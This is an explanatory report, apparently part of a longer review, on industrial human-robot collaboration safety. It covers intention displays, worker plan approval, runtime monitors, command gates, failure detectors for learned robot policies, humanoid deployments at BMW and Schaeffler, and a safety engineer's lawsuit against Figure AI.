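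Few experiments count collisions. In *Mixed Reality as Communication Medium for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022), at least half the participants had no unintended collisions when a headset showed the robot's intentions. Participants were also more willing to step in and help the robot, but the work went no faster. *Evaluating the Impact of Adaptive Extended Reality on Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) compared four types of display with ten people. Average collisions ranged from 0.5 to 1.1 per person, a difference that could be due to chance. Mental demand differed significantly, from 6.9 for the adaptive display to 14.8 for full virtual reality. A less demanding display may also be safer, but the experiment was too small to show this.

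In *Mixed Reality Outperforms Virtual Reality for Remote Error Resolution in Pick-and-Place Tasks* (2025), people who corrected a robot's errors from a distance also rated their workload lower, by 5.5 points, with mixed reality than with a camera view. Despite the title, workload did not differ significantly between mixed and virtual reality.

According to *Augmented Reality Interfaces for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), Hietanen and colleagues tested a headset and a projector, which workers don't have to wear, in the assembly of diesel-engine parts in 2020. Both displays showed the safety zones and the robot's intentions. The robot's idle time was less than half that at workstations where people and robots did not collaborate, and total time was 20–24% lower. Much of the gain may therefore come from sharing the space rather than from the display.

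Simple lights give much less information. *Safe and Transparent Robots for Human-in-the-Loop Meat Processing* (2025) describes a cutting robot whose lamp is normally green, turns yellow when a person and the robot get close, and turns red when the robot has stopped for a person or an unexpected object. Such a lamp would show the gearbox worker that the arm had stopped, but not which bolt it would go to next. The evidence on speech and text comes mostly from mobile robots. *A Service Robot's Guide to Interacting with Busy Customers* (2025) cites a 2024 study of people passing a robot in a narrow hallway. Novices strongly preferred instructions such as "please continue moving forwards", while experienced users preferred the robot to announce only its own intention. A factory might therefore give new workers fuller messages and shorten them later.

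### Operators at a bearing plant

Most of these participants were not factory workers, but *Deployment and Evaluation of a Flexible Human-Robot Collaboration Model* (Murali, Darvish and Mastrogiovanni, 2020) tested a planner with ten production-line workers and supervisors from Schaeffler, which makes wheel bearings. The planner extends Darvish and colleagues' FlexHRC system and shows the worker the suggested next step on a screen.

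The operators first inspected and packed the parts by hand. They then inspected each part and left the packing to a robot arm. In the final round, they could also stop the moving arm by pushing against it, take the part and pack it themselves. When they did, the planner switched to another route through its graph and continued with the next part.

Filling a pallet took 8.03 minutes with the robot and 3.15 by hand, about two and a half times as long, although the paper says the time "almost doubles". A speed limit of 0.25 m/s accounted for much of the difference. The planner took 2.5 s of an eight-minute run. Six of the 30 runs failed, five because the robot grasped badly or dropped a part and one because an operator moved a part after the camera had located it. Operators no longer had to lift parts weighing up to 5.5 kg into the pallet.

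Murali and colleagues conclude that the collaboration was fluent, because either the operator or the robot was active nearly all the time. But the robot's movements took up more than 80% of the run, so the operators presumably spent much of it waiting.

Murali and colleagues used only a questionnaire to assess whether the operators understood the robot. The nine operators who returned it agreed that the screen helped them understand the robot's intentions, and eight felt safe beside the robot. They rated work with the robot as more flexible and more comfortable than manual work, but not significantly less mentally demanding. Unlike Qu and colleagues, Murali and colleagues did not hide the display and ask what the arm would do next. They call the trial a pilot and do not claim statistical significance for its results.

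Workers may not override a planner even when they can. *On the Manipulation of Articulated Objects in Human-Robot Cooperation Scenarios* (Capitanelli, Maratea and colleagues, 2018) summarises a field study by Gombolay and colleagues, who found that people liked choosing their own tasks but put the team's performance first when the two conflicted. A follow-up found that they preferred partial to full control. A gearbox worker with doubts about a plan may therefore let it run if rejecting it would hold up the line.

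### Why this step and not that one?

If the software can answer questions, a worker who doubts a plan can do more than accept or reject it. In a *contrastive explanation*, the software compares the planner's choice with an alternative that the worker has in mind.

1. It turns the question into a constraint. For "why does the arm insert this shaft and not me?", the constraint assigns that step to the worker. For "why the seal before the shafts?", it reverses the order.
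2. It adds the constraint to the original planning problem and runs the planner again.
3. It checks the new plan with a validator and compares it with the old one, for example on time or distance.

If the planner finds a worse plan under the worker's constraint, the difference between the two plans explains its original choice. If it can prove that no plan meets the constraint, the worker's alternative is impossible. Sometimes the new plan is better, and the worker has improved on the original. The comparison is clearest with a planner that searches systematically. A language model given a new prompt may change other steps too, and then the worker can't tell which change made the plan better or worse.

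In the gearbox cell, suppose the worker needs 6 s to start each bolt and the arm needs 5 s to tighten one. The planner has the arm follow one bolt behind, which finishes the bolting in 41 s and the job in 105 s. The worker asks why the arm comes so close behind. The software could translate that question in two ways:

| Constraint added | Bolting | Whole job | Within two minutes? |
|---|---|---|---|
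| None (the original plan) | 41 s | 105 s | Yes |
| Start all six bolts before tightening any | 66 s | 130 s | No |
| Stay three bolts behind while the worker is starting bolts | 51 s | 115 s | Yes |

With the first constraint, the answer is that waiting would take 25 s longer and break the two-minute limit. This is true and persuasive, but it supports a plan that puts a turning nutrunner beside the worker's fingers. With the second, the arm works on the opposite side of the ring of bolts and the job still finishes in time. The worker would at least learn that this plan exists, though it would need its own risk assessment because a hand is still at the cover.

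Neither answer mentions fingers, because the explanation comes from the same incomplete rules as the plan. Workers will ask for an explanation only if they suspect a problem. It can still help those who spot the danger, by showing that speed is the only reason for the close approach.

PlanHRC, the planner that Capitanelli and colleagues built, is an alternative that doesn't use words. Like FlexHRC, it adapts when a person does a step their own way. But it doesn't compare the new plan with the one it dropped, so the worker doesn't learn the disadvantages of either choice.

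It is not yet known whether contrastive explanations help workers find faulty plans. Rosen and colleagues showed people where the arm would go but gave no reasons, and Murali and colleagues asked people about their understanding but did not test it. A proper test would give two groups the same plans, some with deliberate faults, and show explanations to only one group. If the explanations made people accept more good plans and reject more faulty ones, d′ would rise. If people accepted more plans of both kinds, the explanations would only have raised their trust.

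Asking people whether an explanation helped is not enough, because their ratings can be misleading. Rosen's participants gave the stop button the highest usability score, although they made the most mistakes with it. Dragan's participants rated legible motion as more predictable than motion designed to be predictable. But when 16 other people watched videos without having to guess the goal, about 70% said the motion designed to be predictable matched their expectations better.

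### Approval by the worker

A factory could require the worker to approve every plan before the arm moves. If each job takes two minutes, the worker must judge 240 plans in an eight-hour shift. If one plan in a thousand is dangerous, a dangerous one comes up about every four shifts. Suppose the worker judges plans as well as Rosen's participants judged movements with a headset.

With a d′ of 1.79 and no bias towards accepting or rejecting plans, the worker would catch about 81% of the dangerous plans. The worker would also reject 19% of the sound ones, or about 44 per shift, which hardly anyone would keep up for long. A more lenient worker with the same d′, who rejected only 1% of the sound plans, would catch about 30% of the dangerous ones. With the monitor's d′ of 0.94, that share would be 8%.

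That calculation assumes that attention doesn't decline. People who watch for rare events tend to miss more of them as time passes, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Rosen's participants judged only 14 movements with each display and had good reason to expect collisions, so their results can't show how far performance would fall over a shift with almost no faults.

Approval also takes time. In the gearbox job, the arm makes at least eight movements: one for the housing, one for the cover and six for the bolts. Judging them all with a headset, at 12 s each, would take 96 s of a two-minute job. With a monitor it would take 155 s, longer than the job. Approving the task plan as a list of steps is quicker, but a list doesn't show how close the nutrunner comes to a hand.

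The Machinery Regulation's principle of avoiding monitoring that needs long concentration therefore makes practical sense. A manufacturer who counts the worker's approval as a protective measure is relying on 240 careful judgements a shift. According to the meat-cutting study, it is not feasible to assume that a co-worker will carefully watch the robot's cutting path every time. The duty to communicate planned actions is still useful because a worker who knows the next step can coordinate with the arm, but the arm must be safe even when nobody is looking at the screen.

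Approval makes more sense if the factory asks for it rarely. Software can check every plan against the written rules and ask for the worker's approval only when a kind of plan is new to the cell. If that happens five times a shift, the worker can spend a minute on each plan. The screen should show how the plan differs from the last approved one, and the worker should be able to reject it without losing pay or having to justify the delay.

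### What short trials leave out

No participant in these experiments used the system long enough for it to become routine. Dragan's participants did the tea task four times, including practice, and each Schaeffler operator completed one trial after a rehearsal. People may pay attention to a new display for an hour but stop noticing it after a month. Routine could also help people learn what the arm usually does, but they may then be slower to notice a plan that differs.

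The experiments also involved limited danger. Rosen's participants were protecting blocks, and the arm did not move while they used the two displays. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), 15 people steered an arm limited to 5 cm/s, a twentieth of the gearbox arm's top speed. The researchers did not interrupt those runs to ask what people thought the robot would do, partly because stopping the arm could create a safety risk. Dragan and colleagues suspect that being in a laboratory made their participants trust the robot too much, since many worked calmly beside an arm whose movements they could not interpret.

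Part of this criticism doesn't apply to the Schaeffler trial, whose participants were real operators handling real parts. They too became comfortable with the robot. But the researchers filmed them in front of an audience, which Murali and colleagues say encouraged the operators to do their best. The sessions also lasted only a few minutes, so they couldn't reproduce the fatigue of an eight-hour shift.

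A factory could study workers' attention over a longer period by occasionally showing them a faulty plan that the robot's controller would refuse to run. To detect a fall from 80% to 60% in the share of faults workers catch, it would need to plant about 80 faults at the start and another 80 later. At two faults per worker per shift, each set of 80 would take one worker 40 shifts, or ten workers four shifts each.

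## Records and monitors while the plan runs

A worker who approves a plan can miss a fault in it, and a sound plan can still go wrong once the arm is moving. The gearbox cell therefore needs software that keeps checking during the job. It also needs records that an engineer can use later to work out what happened.

### The record of one decision

At 10:42, the arm made a protective stop on its way to the third bolt. Explaining the stop requires a record of the sensor input, the software's estimate of the situation, the model and program versions, the plans that the planner compared, the check it applied, the command it sent and the result. In this cell, the camera takes an image every 0.2 s, and the hand detector takes 0.3 s to process each one.

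| Time | Item | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 7.00 | Sensor input | Image: hand at bolt 4 |
| 7.20 | Sensor input | Image: hand back at bolt 3 |
| 7.30 | State estimate | Bolt 3 started, hand at bolt 4 (from the 7.00 image) |
| 7.35 | Versions | Planner 3.2, hand detector 1.7 |
| 7.35 | Candidate plans | Tighten bolt 3 now, or wait for the worker to start bolt 4; the planner picks the first because it is faster |
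| 7.38 | Check | "No hand at the bolt to be tightened": passed |
| 7.40 | Command | Move to bolt 3 |
| 7.50 | State estimate | Hand at bolt 3 (from the 7.20 image) |
| 8.00 | Command | Separation monitoring signals a stop |
| 8.40 | Result | Arm at standstill, 12 cm short of bolt 3 |

The worker had gone back to a bolt that had started crooked. The check at 7.38 used a 0.38 s old image that showed the hand still at bolt 4. The software had the correct estimate by 7.50, but nothing compared it with the command already under way. If the cell repeated the check with each new estimate, it would cancel the movement at 7.50, half a second before the protective stop.

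All the entries must use the same clock. If the camera's clock were 0.25 s fast, the second image would be stamped 7.45, after the command. The detector would seem very quick, and the engineer would wrongly conclude that the worker reached back after the arm had started moving.

The engineer can also test a repair by rerunning the decision with the recorded inputs and the same software versions. A language model may answer differently the second time, so the record has to include its original answer as well as its input.

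### Following a decision across programs

These entries come from several programs, and *tracing* connects them. Each program attaches the same identifier to every message that belongs to one decision and records when its part started and ended. Tracing tools for ROS 2, a widely used open-source robot software system, can follow a camera image through each program it triggers until one sends a motor command. Such a trace would quickly reveal the 0.3 s spent in the hand detector.

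Data from different makers' equipment also needs a common format. OPC UA, an industrial standard for exchanging data, can give each value a name, a type, a status code for its reliability and the time the source measured it. A check can then reject values that are too old.

*Process mining* looks for patterns across many jobs. Software takes a list of events, each with a time, an activity and a case identifier, such as a gearbox's serial number, and works out which sequences of steps occurred and how long each step took. *Actionable Artificial Intelligence for the Future of Production* (Behery, Brauner and colleagues, 2024) describes its use at e.GO Mobile, a German maker of electric cars, where it identified one station on the main assembly line as the major bottleneck.

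They warn that automatic discovery usually gives unintelligible results when many processes run at once. For the printing-press maker Heidelberger Druckmaschinen, they therefore added the bill of materials, which limits the possible sequences of production steps because nobody can finish an assembly before its parts. In the gearbox cell, process mining might show that protective stops cluster in jobs where the worker returns to a bolt, but the engineer would still have to open individual records to learn why.

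### ObsI5

*From Digital Services to Sustainable Ones* (2025) presents ObsI5, a framework that adapts cloud software monitoring tools for use in factories. It builds on OpenTelemetry, an open standard with three kinds of signal. *Metrics* are measurements, such as a motor's temperature. *Logs* describe events, and *traces* describe interactions between people, machines and programs. ObsI5 processes these signals at several stations, some close to the machines, and passes on only what other parts of the company need.

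The framework has four use cases:

- Wearable sensors track workers' heart rate, temperature and stress, and other sensors measure noise and air quality.
- Workers volunteer observations from the shop floor when the system asks for them.
- Supervisors at different plants shift production when a line breaks down.
- AI combines data from the factory and its suppliers, suggests changes and directs questions to the right specialist.

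The researchers tested the framework with simulated devices and workers. They increased the load from zero to 30,000 events a second and measured how long each system took to raise an alert about an abnormal value.

| System | Average time to alert |
|---|---|
| ObsI5, spread over factory and office computers | 0.19 s |
| ObsI5, on central computers only | 2 s |
| Prometheus and Grafana | 24 s |
| Elasticsearch | 68 s |

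The fastest figure holds only for the early part of the test. Above 10,000 signals a second, the small computers near the machines ran out of capacity and alerts came much later. The two established systems store data before evaluating it in periodic batches, so their alert times depend partly on how often those batches are set to run.

The gearbox arm travels 19 cm in 0.19 s. ObsI5 is fast enough to report an overheating motor or a growing queue of unfinished gearboxes, but it is too slow to protect a worker's hand. That protection needs to run much closer to the arm's controller.

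### Turning a rule into a monitor

A runtime monitor checks events against a rule as they happen. Engineers can write the rule in temporal logic with time limits, and software compiles it into a small program. For example, a rule for the gearbox cell might let the nutrunner start only if no hand has been at the cover for the previous half-second. The compiled program needs to store only whether a hand is there now and when the last one left.

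1. When a hand arrives, the program marks the cover as occupied.
2. When the hand leaves, it marks the cover as free and stores the time.
3. When the nutrunner starts, it returns "violated" if the cover is occupied or became free less than 0.5 s ago. Otherwise it returns "satisfied".

The program doesn't depend on the plan, so it works for all 3,168 plans. A rule about future events also needs the verdict "undecided". For example, if the worker must confirm every stop within ten seconds, the verdict after a stop is "undecided" until the worker confirms it or the time runs out.

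Behery and colleagues connected such a monitor to a factory's message stream and had it halt the system after a violation. They tested it in an industrial-style set-up on a task from a windshield manufacturer. A companion program compared the system's behaviour with its specification and found small deviations, none of which spoiled the product. Engineers have to rebuild this program by hand whenever a component's software changes.

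Because messages could arrive late, the team used only rules about the past. Delays can still cause such a monitor to return the wrong result. If the message "hand at cover" arrives 0.2 s after "nutrunner started", the monitor will already have returned "satisfied". Behery and colleagues also found their monitor too slow for industrial control cycles of a few milliseconds, and they recommend it for less urgent requirements.

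### A gate in front of the controller

The monitor reports its result after the nutrunner has started. A *command gate* sits between the planner and the controller and checks each command before the machine acts. Breu (2026), in *The Industrial Orchestration Layer*, compares such a gate to a firewall and a translator. The gate tracks the state of every machine, tests AI commands against fixed rules, and logs each decision with the reasons for it. The article comes from Siemens, which makes industrial control systems, and reports no tests.

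When a language model proposes to tighten bolt 3, a gate for the gearbox cell could work as follows.

1. It accepts only commands in a fixed format, so free text goes no further.
2. It looks for the action on a permitted list. "Tighten" is on the list and "switch off scanner" isn't.
3. It compares the speed, load and position with the validated envelope.
4. It tests the current conditions: the worker has started the bolt, and no hand is near it.
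5. It forwards the command, keeps testing those conditions while the arm moves, and withdraws permission if one of them fails.

The fifth step would have caught the fault at 10:42. A gate that stopped after the fourth step would have approved the movement because it would have used the same outdated estimate as the planner.

Commands that are harmless alone can be dangerous in sequence. Opening the gripper is fine when the housing rests in the fixture, but drops the housing if the arm has just lifted it. The gate's fourth step therefore has to account for what the arm is holding.

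Vision-language-action models are harder to check because they produce a stream of small, unnamed movements. A gate can limit the speed and space of each movement, much as a safety shield does, but it can't determine from the next few centimetres of motion whether the model is about to insert the shaft or drop it.

### Failure detectors for learned policies

A *failure detector* estimates during a run whether the learned policy will fail at its task. It calculates a score, which can come from different signals, and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold.

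- **The model's internal state.** *SAFE* (2025) takes the numbers that a vision-language-action model computes just before its output and feeds them into a small network trained on successful and failed runs. This adds less than a millisecond.
- **Disagreement among samples.** A method called STAC has the policy generate many possible movements, typically 256, at each step. It compares them with the movements generated one step earlier for the same stretch of time. A large difference suggests erratic behaviour.
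- **Unfamiliar input.** Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, present FAIL-Detect, which learns what successful runs look like and scores how far a new run departs from them. It needs no examples of failure.

*Conformal prediction* sets the threshold. Suppose the arm inserts a shaft successfully 19 times, and an engineer notes the highest score in each run. If a 20th successful run takes place under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to hold any of the 20 ranks. It therefore exceeds all the others with a probability of 1 in 20. Setting the threshold at the highest of the 19 scores limits false alarms to 5% of successful runs. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses exactly these numbers. In general, with N successful runs and a permitted false-alarm rate α, the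 threshold is the kth lowest of the N scores, where

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉.

SAFE and FAIL-Detect vary the threshold during the task, because a score that is normal while the arm is inserting a shaft may indicate a problem while the arm is waiting.

The guarantee covers only false alarms, as *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) acknowledges for its detector, FIPER. A detector that never raises an alarm would meet any false-alarm limit while missing every failure. The guarantee also no longer holds when conditions differ from those of the calibration runs.

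### Detection rates and false alarms

SAFE was tested on OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST, vision-language-action models from 2024 and early 2025. The main measure is the probability that a failed run scores higher than a successful one, so guessing gives 50%. On simulated tasks new to the detector, SAFE averaged 78% and the best alternative averaged 74%. On a real arm, no method exceeded 64% on new tasks. In three of five test settings, SAFE raised more false alarms on new tasks than conformal prediction should have allowed.

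Simulated tests can make a failure detector look better than it is. A simulator may end a run as soon as the robot succeeds but let failures continue until time runs out, so a detector that only counted the seconds would look perfect. *SAFE* avoids this by comparing all runs of a task at the same elapsed time.

Xu and colleagues measured FAIL-Detect by averaging the share of failures it caught and the share of successes it didn't flag. It reached about 76% in simulation and 74% on real arms. These figures use the best scoring method for each setting, which a factory would have to choose in advance. When the researchers crumpled the towel the robot had to fold, or used a green towel instead of the white and grey ones from training, detectors calibrated under normal conditions sometimes flagged almost every run, including the successful ones. New gloves at the gearbox bench could cause similar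 false alarms.

Results for detecting failures by disagreement among samples vary widely. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), STAC caught 99% of erratic failures. Combined with a vision-language model that checks for stalled progress, it caught all failures, with 13% false alarms. In SAFE's simulated tests, STAC averaged only 65% on new tasks, but those tests used 10 samples per step instead of 256. When Xu and colleagues ran STAC with the full 256, each step took 1.45 s, compared with 0.04 s for their own best method, and the alarms usually came after a successful run would have finished.

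In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested SAFE under changed conditions, including clutter, different lighting and reworded instructions. They then added runs with such changes to its training and calibration data. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and equal 1 for a perfect detector.

| Setting | Alarm on every run | SAFE | SAFECAST |
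|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, π0 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Simulation, OpenVLA | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Real arm, π0 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Real arm, π0-FAST | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

The varied data helped in every setting. But on the real arm with π0, both detectors scored below an alarm that goes off every time. The high failure rate raises that alarm's score, and the scores average over nine thresholds, some of which no factory would choose. Even so, the results are a poor basis for letting a learned policy work unattended.

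False alarms matter more when failures are rare. Suppose 5 of the 240 gearbox jobs in a shift go wrong, and a detector catches 80% of failures and raises false alarms in 5% of successful jobs. It will raise 4 correct alarms and about 12 false ones. If it raised false alarms in 13% of successful jobs, there would be about 31 false ones. Workers who keep finding nothing wrong will soon dismiss the alarms.

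### Alarms that come too late

*Progress Probes P²* (2026) defines detection time as the first moment when the score exceeds the threshold, averaged over the failed runs that trigger an alarm. This average excludes missed failures, so a detector that catches only obvious early failures looks fast. SAFE uses a fairer method, counting a missed failure as if the alarm had come at the end of the run.

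For the gearbox worker, the time between the alarm and the harm matters most. The arm needs 0.4 s to stop, so if the detector takes 0.04 s, the problem must be detectable at least 0.44 s before the harm. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, the alarm came as a part slipped from the gripper. A shaft that slips out 50 cm above the bench lands in 0.32 s, before the arm can stop.

Some newer detectors therefore look ahead. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) combines a detector for the current image with a model that predicts the consequences of the next proposed action before the robot carries it out. Others try to raise fewer alarms. FIPER raises an alarm only when the input is unfamiliar and the policy's actions are also uncertain. If two detectors like the one above made independent errors, requiring both to raise an alarm would cut the 12 false alarms per shift to less than one, but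 would also lower detection from 80% to 64%. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) uses a vision-language model to discard harmless oddities, such as a changed background.

All these detectors predict whether the task will fail, not whether someone will get hurt. The overlapping bolting plan, for example, would count as a success, so a failure detector can't replace the scanner.

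### Choosing a response

After an alarm, the cell has to reach a safe state, which depends on what the arm is doing.

| Response | When it suits the gearbox cell | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and stay | The arm is moving towards the cover with nothing in its grip | A hand that is already trapped stays trapped |
| Retreat | The arm has pinned a hand against the housing | The arm hits someone behind it |
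| Hold the load | The heavy cover is hanging from the gripper | The gripper opens if it loses power or air pressure |
| Hand over to the worker | A bolt is crooked and the software can't tell why | The worker reaches in before the arm is secure, or doesn't know what it was doing |

A handover takes seconds because the worker first has to understand the situation. The arm should therefore stop and secure its load before it signals for help, and restart only after the worker confirms. Requiring confirmation would also prevent the unexpected restart that Hanna and colleagues listed as a hazard.

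Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that stopping halfway through an action can itself create risks. Engineers should approve an exit for each stage in advance. These exits must also cover cases where permission is withdrawn even though nothing is broken and the movement may be safe. Gill-Lakhowal recommends testing by withdrawing permission at random points, comparing the machine's behaviour with the approved exit, and recording how long the withdrawal takes to reach the motors.

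Interrupting the job only at random points can miss short stages. If the cover is close enough to trap a finger during only one second of a two-minute job, 100 random tests have a 43% chance of never hitting that second. The engineer should therefore also interrupt every stage deliberately.

A detector that identifies the kind of failure can help choose the response. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) describes a robot that reads gauges and sorts its runs into successes, known failures and anomalies. The robot could then retake an image it misread, but call a person for something it has never seen. *RESCUE* (2026) judges alarms by whether acting on them helps. It restores the robot and its policy to a saved state, tries different interventions from there and compares the cost of completing the task after each one. By this standard,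 even a correct alarm is worthless if no available response improves the outcome.

### Robots that have to balance

IEC 60204-1, the standard for machines' electrical equipment, defines three ways to stop a machine: cutting the power at once, braking under control and then cutting the power, or braking under control and keeping the power on. A robot arm bolted to the floor can usually use any of them, provided its brakes hold it up.

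A two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its posture. Suppose its centre of mass is 0.9 m above the floor and it is leaning by 3° when the power goes off. Even if its joints locked, it would behave like an upside-down pendulum, and its lean would grow roughly as

θ(t) = 3° × cosh(3.3t),

where t is in seconds and 3.3 is the square root of gravity divided by height. It would lean by 30° after 0.9 s. Limp joints would probably fold sooner. If the robot weighs 60 kg and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 m, the fall releases about 470 J, almost a thousand times the 0.49 J limit used earlier for a blunt impact on a hand. A person underneath wouldn't absorb all of that energy, but even a small part would be dangerous.

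Such a robot has to keep its power on after an alarm, step away from people if it can, and kneel or sit before switching off. Reaching a safe state therefore depends on the same motors, sensors and balance software that may have caused the alarm. A support frame or a wide wheeled base avoids this problem at a gearbox bench, where the robot has little need to walk.

### When the stated reason isn't the cause

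Breu's gate logs the reasons behind each decision. For a planner that searches a graph, it can log the actual comparison of scores. A language model writes an explanation, such as "bolt 3 is next because the worker has moved to bolt 4". That explanation may be plausible even if it had no influence on the choice.

An engineer can test the explanation by editing the recorded input so that the worker's hand is at bolt 3. If the planner still chooses bolt 3, the worker's position was not the deciding factor. The engineer should run both the original and edited inputs many times, because a language model's answers can vary by chance. This test shows which inputs affect the choice, but not how the model combines them.

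Detectors can also respond to signals their designers did not intend. Xu and colleagues found that their learned scores sometimes depended more on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the camera images. The record should therefore treat a stated reason as model output and keep it separate from measured inputs and check results.

### Records that watch the worker

The record of the third bolt also shows the worker's hesitation. With six bolts in each of 240 jobs, the cell collects 1,440 timings a shift, enough for a manager to rank workers by speed or notice who slows down after lunch. ObsI5 goes much further, because it can combine workers' health data with their positions. One of its programs works out which qualified workers are nearest to a machine, which is useful in an emergency but requires location data for everyone.

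*From Digital Services to Sustainable Ones* presents health monitoring as a way to build trust between workers and their supervisors, and it assumes that workers take part willingly. Willingness is hard to judge when the employer asks them to take part. The framework can anonymise data before passing it on, but if a cell has only one worker, anyone with the shift rota can identify that person. Such records are still personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and the employer may collect only what the stated purpose requires.

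The factory keeps these records to reconstruct faults, so it can discard much of the data. The cell could overwrite its camera images every minute and save them only after a stop or an alarm. For routine jobs, it could store the distance between hand and tool without an image or a name. The factory could also agree with workers' representatives on who may open a saved record, bar its use for rating performance, and let the worker involved see it. Records that the law requires the factory to keep for a year or more should go into a separate file, so that a long retention period for safety decisions doesn't lead the factory to keep a record of every movement of the worker's hands.

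## Factory deployments, accident records and surveys

A factory's logs can show what caused a particular stop at one bench, but companies rarely share them. Outsiders have to rely on what companies publish about their robots and on injury records kept by public bodies. The company material covers the newest robots but comes mostly from people who sell them. The main studies of accident records, which are more independent, end before those robots reached factories.

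### Figure's robots at BMW

Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes an 11-month trial of a humanoid robot, Figure 02, at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The robot took sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and placed them on a welding fixture, where conventional six-axis arms welded them. It had to place parts to within 5 mm in 2 s. Assembly Magazine (2025) reports that the trial used two robots.

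Figure AI reports more than 1,250 hours of running time, 90,000 parts and 30,000 cars. The part and car totals are consistent, since at three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts take 30,000 cycles, or one per car. In ten-hour shifts, 1,250 hours is 125 shifts, or about six months of weekdays, which matches the company's mention of six months of daily running. The robots therefore seem to have worked regularly for only about half of the 11-month deployment.

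The company also set three targets. A whole cycle had to take 84 s, including 37 s for loading. More than 99% of the cycles in each shift had to end with all three parts correctly in place. The third target was zero interventions per shift, meaning that nobody had to pause or reset the robot. The account gives no results for these targets, but it mentions lessons from "every intervention logged", so there were presumably some interventions.

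The totals don't supply that missing information. Dividing 1,250 hours by 30,000 cycles gives 150 s per cycle, well above the target, but the robot may have spent much of that time waiting for the line. At 240 cycles a shift, the robot could make up to two faulty loads per shift and still meet the accuracy target.

Ulrich Wieland, who runs production control and logistics at BMW Manufacturing, confirms the trial in Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Retooling & Maintenance at BMW*, calling it a successfully completed pilot. He says the company looks forward to using the next model, Figure 03, to put parts in sequence for the line. BMW's interest in using more robots is a good sign for the work, but a safety engineer can't learn from it how often someone had to walk up to the robot.

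The maker also does not explain whether people could come within the robot's reach, or which decisions a learned model made. The job hardly tested task planning in any case, because picking up a part, carrying it and putting it down always happen in the same order.

Even if the robots ran all 1,250 hours without a dangerous failure, the rate of such failures could still be as high as 3 in 1,250 hours under the rule for zero-failure tests. That is 2,400 times the upper limit for performance level d. If people stayed out of reach, those hours would also include hardly any of the encounters between people and robots that matter for safety.

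### Agility's robots in a cage

Agility Robotics, based in Oregon, makes a two-legged robot called Digit. A mid-2026 Wall Street Journal report, also carried by Mint, describes Agility's robots working inside a Plexiglas cage at an auto-parts factory. The report doesn't name the factory, but it is probably Schaeffler's plant in Cheraw, South Carolina. Schaeffler is also the company whose operators tested the FlexHRC planner.

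NVIDIA, which supplies simulation software for the project, says that Digit loads and unloads washing-machine housings at Cheraw. The plant has run Digit in eight-hour daily shifts since early 2025, for about 15 months, according to the *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)* from New Market Pitch, which sells market research. At five shifts a week, that would be about 2,600 hours, twice the total at BMW.

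| | Figure 02 at BMW | Digit at Schaeffler |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Loading sheet metal into a welding fixture | Loading and unloading washing-machine housings |
| Duration | 11 months, completed by November 2025 | Since early 2025 |
| Running time | More than 1,250 hours | About 2,600 hours, estimated from the shifts |
| Interventions | Target of zero per shift, no result | Unknown |
| People kept apart? | Unknown | Probably, by a cage |
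| Independent support | BMW confirms the pilot; the totals are the maker's | A market-research firm gives the shifts; the task is a supplier's description |

NVIDIA says the Cheraw work proves that a single foundation model, a large network trained to handle many tasks, can do delicate, high-tolerance jobs. NVIDIA is a supplier, and its claim would need an error rate and a tolerance to support it. Praise from Schaeffler would not be independent either, because Agility Robotics, which makes the robots, announced that Schaeffler took a minority stake in the company when it agreed to buy them.

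Caging a robot makes its safety case much simpler. If the barrier is strong enough and opening its door stops the robot, nobody needs to predict what the model will do next. But evidence from a caged robot doesn't show how it would behave beside a person.

In November 2024, Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, was confident that the company would deliver a humanoid able to work safely alongside people within 24 months, according to Robotics 24/7's *Agility Robotics to deploy humanoids with Schaeffler Group*. That period ends next month. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to leave their cages within 18 months, but adds that the safety standards are not ready. Counted from October 2026, those 18 months end in April 2028, just before the planned publication of the standard for balancing robots.

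Makers of humanoid robots told the Wall Street Journal that they knew of no serious injuries or deaths caused by the robots. This is only limited reassurance, because few of the robots exist. New Market Pitch estimates that there are about 75 Digits worldwide, with a plausible range of 40 to 150. If 75 robots each ran 2,000 hours a year with no serious injury, their combined 150,000 hours would rule out only injury rates above 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is 20 times the limit for level d. This calculation again does not account for the cages.

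### A safety engineer's lawsuit

Some of Figure AI's safety tests may become public through a court case. Robert Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, sued it on 21 November 2025 in federal court in the Northern District of California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He alleges that the company fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives.

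Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* summarises the allegations. Gruendel says he warned the chief executive and the chief engineer that the robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull. He also says that one robot malfunctioned and cut a quarter-inch-deep gash into a steel refrigerator door. He had prepared a safety roadmap for two prospective investors, and he claims the company "gutted" it in the same month it closed a large investment round. Kalil reports in *'Skull-Cracking Force'* that the skull claim refers to tests of Figure 02, the model that worked at BMW.

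Figure AI says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance. It calls his allegations falsehoods and says it will discredit them in court. Gruendel wants damages and a jury trial. No court appears to have ruled on the allegations.

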